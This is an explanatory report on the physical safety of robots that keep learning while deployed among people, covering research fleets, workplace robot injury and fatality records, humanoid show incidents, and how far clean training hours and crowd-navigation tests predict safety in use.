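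About once a second, the robot generated 128 candidates for its next movement. A neural network estimated the chance that each would lead to a successful sort. The program kept the 13 with the highest estimates and generated new candidates similar to them, and the robot carried out the best of this second batch. This quick search was imperfect, so the robot's choices varied a little, which led it to explore somewhat.

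Three measures limited what the robot could do at a station:

- The candidate movements kept the gripper inside a box around and above the trays, and the base inside a rectangle in front of them. The gripper could not point upwards.
- The robot mapped its surroundings with depth sensors and cut a movement short before any part except its fingers would hit something on the map.
- All motion stopped if the force at the wrist exceeded 7 N.

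A force of 7 N is only a twentieth of the 140 N limit for sustained contact with a person's hand. But a sensor in the robot's wrist mainly measures force on the gripper, so it could miss a blow from the robot's elbow or base. It also reacts too late to prevent the first spike of force.

Herzog and colleagues say these measures are meant to prevent damage to the robot and its environment, and they do not discuss people separately. This matters because, although the box around the trays keeps the gripper away from someone standing a few steps to the side, anyone who drops a cup into a tray puts a hand inside the box.

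Two other features probably reduced the risk. The learned policy took control only after the robot had parked at a station, so it did not steer the robot through corridors. The policy also stayed fixed between updates. After each week of operation, the engineers retrained the policy on all the data so far, used recorded data to pick the best candidate, and sent it to the fleet.

In the offices, the robots mainly learned about unfamiliar rubbish. The engineers used the office data to improve the policy, the object-recognition program, and the program that made simulated images look realistic. Since most office messes appeared only once, the engineers also recreated the common ones in the classrooms, where the robots could attempt them repeatedly. They did this to collect data faster, but it is also a sensible safety practice because the robots make most of their mistakes outside the offices.

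In one test, the engineers set up the same kind of scene in the classrooms and the offices, and the robots succeeded about equally often (92.7% and 93%). The robots had more trouble with ordinary office rubbish. The table shows how much they reduced the weight of misplaced waste.

| Period | Station visits | Reduction in misplaced waste |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 to February 2022 | 51 | 52% |
| November 2021 to April 2022 | 15 | 53% |
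| May to August 2022 | 277 | 39% |

The first two periods fell during the pandemic, when there was little rubbish and presumably few people for a robot to hit. Performance dropped when the buildings became busier. The robots came across overflowing trays, spilled liquids and glass bottles. A gripper that breaks a bottle can injure someone without touching them. These results cover 343 visits, or 9% of the total.

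Herzog and colleagues do not report how often the 7 N limit stopped a robot, whether a robot touched an office worker, or whether anyone complained or got hurt. The reward was 1 for a correct sort and 0 otherwise, so it did not reflect any of these events. The length of the office trial is also unclear, because the paper gives it as two years in one passage and 14 months in another. The published figures are good evidence that robots can improve at a useful job in a working office, but nobody can calculate a rate of injury or contact from them.

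### Robots that approached people on purpose

A robot has to encounter pedestrians to learn how they react to it, whereas it can learn to sort rubbish in an empty room. For *SACSoN*, Hirose, Shah and colleagues (2023) sent two small robots around three university buildings to record such encounters. The robots, built on Roomba vacuum bases, travelled 58.7 km in 75 hours and had more than 4,000 encounters with people.

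The researchers collected half of this data with a policy they had trained to approach people. A robot that keeps its distance records few close encounters, so it learns little about how people react to it. In a separate check with five volunteers, the approaching policy reduced the robot's average distance to a person from 2.67 m to 2.43 m.

The encounters trained a model that predicts where a person will walk. The researchers then used the model to train a less intrusive policy. For each plan, they compared the person's predicted path if the robot carried it out with the predicted path if the robot stopped to give way. With h_go and h_stop as the predicted positions on these paths, they penalized the average squared difference over the next N steps:

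(1/N) Σ ‖h_stop − h_go‖²

A plan gets a penalty if it would make someone step aside who would have walked straight ahead past a stationary robot. A second penalty discourages the robot from entering the person's personal space. The policy learns from these predicted penalties instead of rewards for actions it has tried, so this is not reinforcement learning in the strict sense. The robots did keep changing, though, because the researchers retrained the data-collecting policy at the end of each day on that day's recordings.

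A bumper detected collisions and triggered an automatic recovery. If that failed, the robot could call a remote operator. Over five days of retraining, calls for help fell by 95.5%, to 0.18 per ten minutes of driving. Hirose and colleagues do not report how many of the 4,000 encounters ended in contact, but someone could probably work it out from the bumper signals and camera images in the dataset they released.

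They did count collisions in tests of the finished policies, with 15 runs for each. The robot hit pedestrians 20 times when using an earlier policy that did not account for people. With the new method, it hit them 8 times after training on the ordinary data and once after training on data from the approaching robot. Seeking close encounters therefore seems to have made the finished robot safer, but the passers-by in those encounters bore a risk for the benefit of people who would meet the robot later.

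### Two hours of live learning

In *SELFI*, Hirose, Shah and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to improve the policy from the SACSoN project while the robot drove among people. The robot practised in three parts of one building: an entrance and café area, a second busy entrance, and a loop through narrow office corridors. Most people nearby were ordinary passers-by. In each area, training stopped after 15 laps or two hours.

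The main difficulty is keeping the good habits of the starting policy. Standard methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate how good each action is, and then adjust the policy towards actions with high estimates. An untrained critic gives poor estimates, so it can quickly ruin a competent policy. SELFI avoids this by splitting the estimate into two parts:

Q(s, τ) = J(s, τ) + Q̄(s, a)

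Here s is what the robot senses, τ is its planned sequence of movements, and a is the first of them. J is the score from the original training, which already penalizes predicted collisions and disturbance to people. Q̄ is a correction that the robot learns from experience. It starts close to zero, so at first the robot behaves much as it did before. As the robot gathers experience, the correction begins to account for things the original models got wrong, such as glass walls and thin chair legs.

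The robot chose its speed and direction about three times a second, with a little random noise for exploration. A nearby workstation trained on the results and sent back a new policy about once a minute. The reward at each step was

r = progress towards the goal + C_s + C_d

where C_s is −0.3 if the bumper registers a collision or the floor is too bumpy, and C_d is −0.1 if the robot comes within about half a metre of a person. Hitting a chair therefore costs 0.3 points and hitting a person costs 0.4, provided that the camera recognises the person. Driving over an uneven mat costs as much as hitting the chair.

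The early stage was less dangerous because the robot was small, it started from a competent policy, and people could take control remotely. Interventions fell steadily during training and almost reached zero by the 15th lap. With the other learning methods, interventions rose over the first few laps before falling. Such a rise is especially worrying in a café, because the robot gets worse while people are walking around it.

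After training, the researchers tested the policies for five laps in each area. They asked volunteers to walk along set paths and to slow down, stop or step aside if the robot got in their way. The table gives averages per lap. "Residual RL" adds a learned correction directly to the movements of an existing policy.

| Method | Seconds too close to someone | Collisions with pedestrians | Interventions |
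|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional motion planner | 21.5 | 1.33 | 0.73 |
| Residual RL | 28.7 | 3.20 | 2.07 |
| SACSoN policy with more of its original training | 18.0 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| SELFI | 8.0 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

Over 15 laps, these averages come to 3 collisions with pedestrians for SELFI, or about one every five laps, and 48 for residual RL. SELFI was clearly the best of the four. With a small robot and a bumper, its collisions may have been no more than nudges against the ankle, but the same rate would be unacceptable for a heavy delivery robot. Hirose and colleagues do not give the force of the contacts or say whether anyone got hurt, so the results cannot be compared with ISO's limits.

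Twelve students, scholars and staff also rated the robot after walking near it. They answered nine questions on a seven-point scale without knowing which method controlled it. SELFI had the best ratings overall, and its lead was statistically significant on four questions. The robot trained by residual RL often came too close and occasionally bumped into participants.

The collision counts come from the tests after training. For the live training, Hirose and colleagues report only interventions. They write that they "did not always observe and follow the robot" in that period, because they wanted pedestrians to behave naturally. That choice suits an experiment on natural behaviour, but it makes the intervention rate a weaker measure of safety, because people can't intervene when they aren't watching.

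Two hours per area also understates how long the robot drove among people. The researchers collected 50 hours of driving data in the café area alone while tuning the learning algorithm, and later used it to prepare the policy before live learning. With this extra preparation, the robot needed only one intervention on its first lap and none after the fifth.

An ethics committee at Berkeley decided that neither this study nor the SACSoN project met the federal definition of research with human subjects, although passers-by had not necessarily agreed to take part.

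### Robots that never stop learning

In *Lifelong Autonomous Improvement of Navigation Foundation Models in the Wild*, Stachowicz, Ignatova and Levine (2025) train a more general navigation policy on recordings from many robots, then let it keep learning live wherever a robot uses it. At first, the robot occasionally hit obstacles that were hard to see against the background. After learning on site, it drove through the area without collisions.

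The project's page, *LiReN*, describes a supervising program that runs alongside the policy. It manages the battery, starts a recovery routine when the robot gets stuck and enforces keep-out zones. These zones can keep the robot off a staircase or away from people at a reception desk, but they can't protect someone who walks across its route. The page does not mention people or give a collision rate.

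In *AllDayNav* (2026), a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot kept improving its navigation in a laboratory, a living room and a home. Its success rates approached 100%, but they do not count contact with people. The robot used a laser scanner to avoid obstacles, while a remote server ran the learning over a 5G connection. Such a robot also needs a safe way to stop if the connection drops.

### When a person is part of the task

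Unlike an office worker near a waste-sorting robot, someone who wears a powered knee cannot step away from it. A clinician normally tunes the knee by hand, adjusting settings that control how stiff the joint is and how it moves at each stage of a step. In 2019, researchers at North Carolina State University, the University of North Carolina and Arizona State University used reinforcement learning to tune the knee while the person walked. Their system adjusted 12 settings in about ten minutes, while manual tuning takes hours.

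This exploration is much narrower than it would be with a robot arm or a wheeled base, because the algorithm changes only a few settings between steps and engineers can limit each one in advance. But the usual ways of keeping people and robots apart do not help, since the machine has to push against the wearer's body to work. The main danger is a fall, which a bad setting could cause by making the knee too stiff or too weak at the wrong moment, so a harness or handrail would protect the wearer better than a collision sensor.

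Table tennis also needs a human player, but the table keeps that player away from the robot. In 2024, Google DeepMind reported that its robot played 29 people and won 45% of the matches. The robot had learned its strokes in simulation, using recorded shots from human players to make the practice realistic. During a match, it adapted to its opponent mainly by changing which strokes it chose. People could supply the variety that the simulator lacked while staying out of the arm's reach.

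### Learning on the job in 2026

The largest recent experiment took place at a dedicated site rather than in a public building. Researchers at Tsinghua University, Infinigence AI and the robot maker AgiBot ran the 96-robot fleet in *Learning from Fleet Experience*. In one day, from 10:37 to 18:30 with an hour for lunch, the two-armed robots made 9,834 attempts to pack phones into boxes. They learned by copying actions from their successful attempts, with extra practice on the stages where other attempts had failed.

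The people nearby were operators who recorded whether each attempt succeeded, monitored the robots' safety and reset the scenes. The paper does not describe customers or passers-by at the site. It calls the work learning during deployment, but in terms of who could get hurt, the site was more like Google's classrooms than its offices.

With this learning method, people no longer had to steer the robots, but operators were still exposed because they had to keep reaching into the workspace to put the phones and boxes back. The fleet finished about 24 attempts a minute. If each reset took ten seconds, as in the earlier example of the shared table, the operators together would have spent about 27 hours that day with their hands within a robot's reach.

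The paper reports machine faults in unusual detail. There were 30 incidents on 22 robots:

- 19 began with a computing or network problem.
- 9 began with a hardware fault, for example in a joint, battery or sensor.
- 2 involved a robot that was not ready to start.

These categories account for every incident, and none covers contact with a person. The log records interruptions to data collection, so an arm that brushed an operator's hand and carried on might not appear in it. The paper also does not report how often an operator stopped a robot for safety.

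The robots received movement commands from a remote computer, so a command could arrive after a robot's control program had crashed and restarted. By then, the arm might be in a different position, or someone might be resetting the scene. The system labeled each command and discarded any meant for the program that had crashed. A restarted robot began a new attempt only after its reset. *Learning from Fleet Experience* presents these precautions mainly as a way to keep the training data accurate, but they also remove one cause of unexpected movement that could affect the operators.

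Reimagine Robotics, a company founded by former leaders of Google DeepMind's Applied Robotics team, lets ordinary workers teach its robots. According to Evertiq's *Reimagine Robotics goes public with robots that 'learn on the job'* (2026), a worker shows the robot a task, watches it try and corrects it on the spot. At a plastics business, the company trained robots to look after 3D printers overnight by removing print beds, working latches and pressing buttons. The customer's own staff then used the system to automate washing, curing and drying.

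In a second installation, three robots take apart used hard drives to recover valuable materials. People work with them and help change the process as it runs, whereas the robots in the printer job do much of their work at night. The workers also teach the robots, so they have to stay close enough to see what goes wrong, and the task involves tools and metal parts that may have sharp edges.

Evertiq relays a company press release that does not mention speed or force limits, barriers, injuries or how the robots learn. A robot that changes only when a worker corrects it may explore very little. One that practises by itself overnight could behave differently when the morning shift arrives, and the person who taught it the day before may be the least likely to expect the change.

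## What does the accident record of deployed robots show?

Robots have killed and injured people at work for decades, mostly in factories and often while someone was repairing a machine or clearing a jam. The official records don't note whether the robot was learning, so nobody can tell from them whether a robot that keeps learning is more dangerous than one with a fixed policy. News reports of humanoids hitting people are even vaguer. In the few that explain what controlled the robot, it was a person or a set routine.

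### Deaths during repairs

The fullest count of robot-related deaths in the US comes from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency. Layne (2023), in *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each description to confirm that a robot was involved. Layne found 41 deaths in 26 years, 34 involving fixed robots and 7 involving mobile ones. In 32 cases, the robot hit or crushed the worker while moving under its own power.

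The descriptions of 24 deaths mention maintenance. Seventeen of them give the type of work, and in 12 of those the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Maintenance appears in 42% of cases up to 2004 and in 73% of later ones. The early descriptions were short, so the true share of deaths that involved maintenance may be higher.

Several of these workers had approached a machine that seemed to have stopped. One was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it started again. Another had climbed onto a robot to look for tools when the moulding machine began its next cycle. In the first recorded US case, in 1979, a robot arm at a car plant struck and killed a worker and kept running, and nobody found the body for half an hour.

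Someone who resets the scene for a learning robot runs the same risk, but far more often. Layne's main advice for traditional robots is to keep people out of the guarded area and shut off and lock out the power before any unusual work. If a lockout took two minutes, 200 resets at the shared table would take six hours and 40 minutes of an eight-hour shift. People would soon skip it, so an automatic cut-off at the gate is more practical for a learning robot.

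The number of deaths stayed between seven and nine in each period of about five years, while the number of industrial robots installed worldwide each year rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. If the US followed a similar trend, deaths per robot fell substantially, but Layne did not calculate a rate.

Even the total is uncertain. NIOSH researchers earlier counted 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017). Layne's count is a third lower although it covers two more years, perhaps because it includes only confirmed cases. Layne thinks it is probably still too low, because the search would miss any death whose description used none of the chosen keywords.

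### Amputations, cuts and bruises

OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, requires employers to report any work injury that leads to amputation, loss of an eye or hospital admission. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in these reports for 2015 to 2022, or about ten a year. Fixed robots accounted for 54 accidents and 66 injuries, and mobile robots for 23 accidents and 27 injuries.

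The researchers call for guards and for collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual limbs and fingers. They also want designers to focus on preventing finger amputations after contact occurs. Detecting fingers matters for shields because a camera that tracks a person's torso accurately can still miss a finger beside the gripper.

Most robot injuries are too minor for OSHA's severe injury reports. *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) uses insurance claims instead and identifies 1,076 that involved robots. In 85% of them, the worker needed only medical care or missed no more than a week of work. One claim was for a death, and six were for workers left permanently unable to work. Those six made up about half of the total cost of $8.3 million.

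| Record | Period | Cases | Fixed robots | Mobile robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US deaths | 1992–2017 | 41 | 83% | 17% |
| US severe injuries | 2015–2022 | 77 accidents | 70% | 30% |
| Ohio compensation claims | 2001–2020 | 1,076 | 87% | 6% |

The type of robot is unclear in the remaining Ohio claims. Mobile robots have the largest share in the severe injury reports, which are also the most recent. That may be because warehouses and factories now use more of them, or because a heavy vehicle is more likely to put someone in hospital.

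Many robot-related claims don't involve a robot hitting anyone. In Ohio, 222 claims came from overexertion, such as lifting robot parts or repeatedly loading a machine, and 114 came from falls, slips and trips. In another 165, the worker bumped into an object or equipment. Equipment struck or trapped someone in 445 claims (41%), though in some of those the equipment may not have been the robot. At least 202 claims involved a robot with its power off.

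The most common diagnosis was an open wound, followed by bruising, which supports the concern of Kirschner and colleagues about sharp edges.

Suresh and colleagues classify three-quarters of the claims as involving collaborative robots, but their category is broader than modern arms designed to work beside people. It covers applications such as assembly, welding and material handling, and the claims go back to 2001, when few such arms existed. For more than half of the claims, the reviewers could not tell whether the robot was in a cage.

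Claims fell by 51% over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards and better technology helped, which is plausible because robots became more common in that time. But the researchers had no reliable employee numbers for many firms, so they could not calculate injury rates. Most very large employers insure themselves, so their workers are missing from the data. The data also end in 2020, when the pandemic closed many factories for weeks.

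Temporary workers filed 114 of the 158 claims in the service sector, and 98 of those 114 were working in manufacturing. They often know the workplace less well and have had less safety training. A learning robot would make this harder for them, because even a good briefing may not describe how the robot moves a few days later.

### Warehouses with and without robots

Robots can also change how often people get hurt without touching anyone. Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran compared Amazon warehouses with and without robots, using data from more than 140 warehouses (Such Science, *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*). Severe injuries were 40% lower in the warehouses with robots, but non-severe injuries were 77% higher (George Mason University, *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer*, 2025).

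The researchers count an injury as severe if the person misses work, for example with a broken bone. Non-severe injuries include sprains and repetitive strain that lead to lighter duties but no time off. The robots took over heavy lifting and long walks, which probably explains the drop in severe injuries. The remaining workers did faster, more repetitive work. In online posts, some workers at robotic sites described targets two to three times as high as elsewhere. Non-severe injuries rose most sharply in busy periods such as Prime Day.

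Whether the total number of injuries rises depends on the initial ratio of severe to non-severe injuries. Suppose a warehouse without robots has 100 severe and 100 non-severe injuries a year. If adding robots had the same effect as in the study, it would have 60 severe and 177 non-severe injuries, and the total would rise from 200 to 237. If it started with 100 severe and 40 non-severe injuries, the total would fall from 140 to about 131.

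Published comparisons of Amazon's sites disagree about the total effect.

- Amazon's figures for 2022 favour the robots. Retail Brew (2023) reports that recordable injuries were 15% lower at robotic sites and injuries with time off work were 18% lower.
- A union coalition's figures for 2019 point the other way. OnLabor cites its finding of 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites, 54% more than at the others.

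The findings cover different years and may define injury severity differently. If the coalition's "serious" injuries include those that lead to lighter duties, many of them would count as non-severe in the study by Burtch and colleagues. Simple comparisons between sites also can't separate the effect of the robots from other differences, such as the sites' size or the goods they handle. Burtch and colleagues' finding is the most useful of the three because it separates severe from non-severe injuries.

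None of the four families of safe exploration methods would prevent the strain injuries. A shield can stop the arm at the shared table from hitting the person who sorts cutlery, but if the arm learns to rack cups twice as fast, that person may have to sort twice as fast to keep up. The arm's reward goes up and its safety cost stays at zero, even if the person has a sore wrist six months later.

### Humanoids that hit people

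Humanoid robots rarely appear in the official data, which mostly predate them. The evidence on humanoid incidents comes largely from news reports about viral videos, so dramatic incidents are over-represented and the reports are a poor guide to how often incidents happen. The table lists the main incidents reported since the start of 2025.

| Date and place | What happened | What controlled the movement | Cause |
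|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025, Tianjin | A Unitree H1 moved aggressively towards a visitor at a festival | Not reported | Programming or sensor error suspected |
| November 2025, Xiangyang | A robot's kick hit a five-year-old girl in the mouth | A staff member | Misjudged distance |
| December 2025, China | A Unitree G1 kicked an engineer | Software that copied a person's movements | Not established |
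| March 2026, Linyi | A robot's leg hit a boy near a stage | A set martial-arts routine | The boy had crossed the barrier, and the routine could not stop |
| June 2026, Xinjiang | A robot, probably a Unitree G1, kicked a boy in the stomach | Staff, according to his parents | Not established |
| September 2026, China | A humanoid kicked a remote control out of an engineer's hand | Software meant to copy a person's movements | Malfunction suspected |
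| October 2026, Hangzhou | A Unitree H2-X lost part of a leg after a failed flip | Not reported | Not established |

The June case attracted the most attention. On 1 June, a humanoid robot performing martial-arts moves at an amusement park in Xinjiang spun round and kicked a boy standing nearby, who doubled over in pain. TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026) reports that his parents went to the police and that his injuries were not serious. His mother complained that staff were slow to respond, according to The Online Citizen's *Humanoid robot kicks child during public performance in Xinjiang* (2026).

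It remains unclear why the robot kicked him. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI systems, there were no clear barriers and nobody had established the exact cause. RT en Español's *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026) reports that the parents said staff were operating the robot, but RT is a Russian state outlet and the claim is unconfirmed. In a subheading of Prada's *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (2026), engineers call the robot's behaviour "as intended", but the article does not name them or quote them further.

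The kick could have done much more damage. Prada gives the robot's weight as about 70 pounds (32 kg) and the torque of its joints as over 100 newton metres. If the foot is 60 cm from the joint, that torque can push it with about 167 N, which exceeds the 110 N limit for sustained force on the abdomen. A swinging leg also has momentum, so the peak force of a real kick could be several times higher. The limit is for adult workers, and a small child may be more fragile.

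The two other cases with injured children are better documented. Hu (2026) describes both in *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai about who is responsible for safety at robot shows. In Xiangyang, a science museum employee demonstrating the robot to a kindergarten group stood it too close to the children. The museum settled with the injured girl's parents more than nine months later.

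In Linyi, four humanoids were performing on a stage in a shopping centre. Staff had put up a barrier and repeatedly told people to keep back, but children climbed over it to touch the robots. The rental company said the robots could not interrupt a movement in time once they had received the command. A shield might have helped, but only if the robot could stop mid-kick without falling on a child. The simplest protection would have been a barrier that children could not climb.

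The robots in two other incidents were supposed to copy a person's movements. In December 2025, a Unitree G1 kicked an engineer during such a test and caused him pain, according to the OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025). This machine-written summary in an incident monitor describes the kick as a possible malfunction, though a robot that copies movements perfectly will also copy a kick when someone is standing in front of it. In September 2026, a robot from the Chinese Academy of Sciences kicked the remote control out of an engineer's hand. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) reports an apparent malfunction but does not identify what failed. If the remote was also the way to stop the robot, the kick removed the main safeguard.

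The Tianjin case is the hardest to judge. A visitor held out a hand for a handshake, and the robot reacted in a way that looked like an attack. OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* (2025), another machine-written summary, attributes this to "a programming or sensor error". Those are very different faults, so the summary doesn't identify the cause.

Robots also break without touching anyone. Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) reports that Unitree's H2-X lost part of a leg at a company event one day after its launch. The company had not commented when the article appeared. A loose piece of leg could hit a spectator well beyond the robot's reach. Landymore's *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen* (2026) describes a Chinese robot that ran into a wall, fell on its back and gave off a shower of sparks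 in August 2026 while training for a competition. "Training" could mean that the robot's policy was still changing or just that it was rehearsing.

None of these reports establishes that a robot was learning by trial and error at the time. Some of the robots may have used policies trained in simulation, as Mestres and colleagues' G1 did, but such a policy normally stays fixed during a show. These incidents are therefore mainly evidence about the risks of powerful machines, inadequate barriers and rushed operators.

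More incidents are likely because there are more shows. Hu cites an estimate that China's robot rental market would grow from about 1 billion yuan in 2025 to more than 10 billion in 2026. Operators need no licence, and one former operator said a quick learner can master the controls in an hour or two. An engineer Hu interviewed said many shows leave the robots' force and range of movement at the maximum because it looks better. If the number of shows rises tenfold and the number of injuries rises fivefold, the risk per show halves, but the news will make it seem to have risen.

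### Driverless taxis and pavement robots

Driverless taxis are the only kind of robot with a large published mileage and a human comparison. Researchers at Waymo, a US operator, compared crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers on similar roads. The taxis had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. This is strong evidence, but Waymo did the analysis itself, and the human figures rely on estimates of how many crashes go unreported. The distance is also too short to compare deaths, because US crashes kill a little over one person per 100 million miles. The fleet has driven much further since, and its software has changed. The result doesn't carry over to a robot arm, because taxis are meant to stay away from people, while the arm at the shared table has to work within reach of them.

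Small robots that deliver food along pavements are closer to the robots in this field. They move slowly among pedestrians, and a collision is more likely to bruise an ankle than to kill. But there appears to be no comparison for them on the scale of Waymo's, so individual cases get more weight than they deserve. In an early case from 2016, a security robot weighing about 300 pounds (136 kg) reportedly knocked down a 16-month-old child at a shopping centre in California and kept moving. The child's mother gave this account to a local television station, and Fortune (2016) repeated it. To know whether such robots are dangerous, we would need to know how far they travel among people as well as how many times they hit someone. A person pushing a trolley would be a better comparison than a car driver.

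### What nobody writes down

The most basic problem is that US injury statistics have had no separate code for robots. A surgical robot, for example, shares a category with many other kinds of medical equipment. Researchers therefore search for keywords and read the results one by one. In Ohio, the search produced 2,399 claims, and three reviewers found that fewer than half involved a robot. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* notes that investigators in Washington state also rely on keywords and inspectors' reports, and that a standard classification would help. Layne reports that federal statisticians were considering one.

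Detailed investigations would make up for some of this, but they are rare. When Claims Journal (2019) covered a death involving a robot in Washington, it found only two others in the database of the national programme that investigates workplace fatalities.

Almost no accident records include the hours people spent near robots. Suppose claims fall by half over 20 years. The risk per hour has fallen by about 83% if people spend three times as many hours beside robots by the end, but it hasn't changed if they spend half as many. Researchers can't tell which case they are looking at without the hours. A count of robots is a poor substitute, because one robot may run in a locked cage while another works at a shared table.

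Near misses also go unrecorded, because a compensation claim requires an injury and an OSHA report requires a severe one. The kick that hit a remote control could easily have broken the engineer's fingers, but the public knows about it only because someone filmed it. It is unknown how many similar near misses were never filmed.

These systems all cover people at work, so they miss injuries at home. If a household robot shuts a drawer on a child's hand, no employer has to report it and nobody files for workers' compensation. The parents might complain to the manufacturer, which may keep the complaint private. Insurers would normally build their own record, but a lawyer told Hu that China has almost no history of robot claims and that manufacturers may not want to share their data.

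No official record described here has a field for whether the robot was still learning. Suresh and colleagues note that it would help to record the robot's model number after an injury. That would work well for a factory robot that runs the same program every day, but much less well for a robot like Hirose and colleagues' SELFI, which received a new policy about once a minute. Two such robots with the same model number could behave quite differently, and a single robot's behavior could change within a few hours.

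For a learning robot, an accident report would also need the policy version, when it was last updated, and whether the robot was exploring, following a script or under someone's control. It should also record whether a shield was running and whether it intervened. Most of this is already in the robot's software, so saving the 30 seconds before any contact would be easy. But the manufacturer would have to keep a copy of every policy it sent out, or the one running when someone was hurt might no longer exist when an investigator asked for it.

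## Does a clean training run predict a safe robot in use?

A clean training run is weak evidence that a robot will be safe in use. Papers on learning usually stop when the training does, so hardly any published data follow one robot from training into use. A robot that hurt nobody while its policy was poor may still hurt someone once the policy is good if the run was too short to reveal a rare harm, if the robot now works with different people or tools, or if someone has removed the protection that kept the training clean.

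### How many clean hours are enough?

Suppose a robot injures people at an average rate of r per hour. The chance that it gets through n hours without an injury is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. With 95% confidence, n clean hours therefore rule out only rates above

3/n

The training set of Google's waste-sorting fleet covered 9,527 robot hours. If no injuries occurred in those hours, that would rule out only rates above 63 injuries per 200,000 hours, which is about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. Ordinary US workplaces record between two and three injuries in the same number of hours. A fleet ten times as dangerous as an ordinary workplace would still have about a one in three chance of no injuries over 9,527 hours.

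| Hours without an injury | Highest rate still plausible, per 200,000 hours |
|---|---|
| 2 | 300,000 |
| 540 | 1,100 |
| 9,527 | 63 |
| 250,000 | 2.4 |

One robot working 2,000 hours a year would need 125 years to log the hours in the last row, and a fleet of 96 would need about 16 months. A single injury during those hours would raise the requirement to about 400,000 hours.

The true requirement is probably higher. The workplace figure covers injuries from every cause, including lifting and falls, so a robot that caused injuries at the same rate could double the total. Showing that a robot raises the ordinary rate by no more than a tenth would take about 2.5 million hours without an injury. Hours also count only if someone is close enough to get hurt, and only about 540 of the Google fleet's hours were in offices.

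The formula assumes a constant injury rate, but a learning robot's policy keeps changing. Early hours without injuries are weak evidence about the final policy unless each update is at least as safe as the one before. If a robot gets a new policy every minute, a minute without injuries rules out only rates above three injuries a minute for that version.

Engineers have evidence besides training hours. If they have measured an arm's top speed and effective mass, and know it has no sharp edges, they can estimate the worst blow it could deliver without waiting for one to happen. A shield's safety proof also doesn't depend on the length of the training run. For judging the risk of severe injury, such evidence is more useful than any training record of realistic length.

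### New people and new places

Tests in simulated crowds give the clearest measurements of what happens when conditions change. In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to cross a 12 m square among 20 pedestrians, then tested it under the same conditions and three new ones. In the first, a fifth of the pedestrians could move at up to 2 m/s, twice the robot's top speed. In the second, people walked in tight groups. The third used a different model of how pedestrians avoid one another.

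Like SoNIC, the crowd method described earlier, theirs widens the zone around a pedestrian after poor predictions and uses constrained learning to limit intrusions. The zone's radius changes after each prediction:

new radius = old radius − γ(α − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the person was outside the zone and 0 if not, α is the share of predictions the designers allow to be misses, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.1 m, a miss adds 9 cm and a correct prediction removes 1 cm.

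The table shows the share of episodes that ended in a collision.

| Method | Training conditions | Some people rushing | People in groups | Different pedestrian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdNav++, an earlier method | 13.8% | 26.7% | 18.1% | 7.5% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 7.3% | 25.8% | 28.9% | 4.3% |
| With adaptive zones | 5.9% | 23.0% | 16.9% | 2.6% |
| With adaptive zones and a cost limit | 2.9% | 12.8% | 5.7% | 1.0% |

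The best method remained the best, but its collision rate more than quadrupled when some people hurried. Rankings can also change. Reinforcement learning alone had about half as many collisions as CrowdNav++ under training conditions but more when people walked in groups, though this reversal is uncertain because CrowdNav++'s results with groups varied widely between training runs. Every learned method was safer with the different pedestrian model, so a change of setting does not always increase the danger.

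So many methods now do well under training conditions that those results don't show which ones are better. In *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026), two methods had collision rates of 2.24% and 2.72% under those conditions, and the paper uses changed conditions to tell them apart. *Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance* (2026) tested a person-following robot in an unfamiliar corridor 4.5 m wide, with 20 pedestrians. The robot hit someone in 8.48% of episodes, and most of the other methods did much worse.

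A robot can become less safe simply because it meets a larger crowd than it trained with. In *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) trained a robot among 11 to 16 simulated pedestrians and tested it among up to 21. It reached its goal in more than 99% of episodes but avoided collisions in only 86%. Earlier learned methods had collision-free rates more than 60 percentage points lower.

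More varied training helps some robots but not others. In *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Training Regimes for Social Robot Navigation*, Sigal, Lin and Moon (2023) tested three learning methods in larger or denser crowds than those used in training. For one method, SARL, a curriculum with two kinds of pedestrian behaviour cut collisions from 17% of episodes to 4%. The same training raised another method's collision rate from 16% to 24%. A hand-written controller, designed as if everyone followed its avoidance rule, went from near-perfect results in the original test to collisions in 64% of episodes.

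People can also differ in ways that a machine cannot observe. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) studied simulated diabetes treatment, where, as in tuning a powered knee, the person's body is part of the system. They trained eight safe learning algorithms on one patient at a time and tested them on nine others, over seven days instead of one. Seven of the eight then kept blood sugar in the target range for 8 to 13 percentage points less of the time, while the eighth did poorly with every patient, including the one it was trained on.

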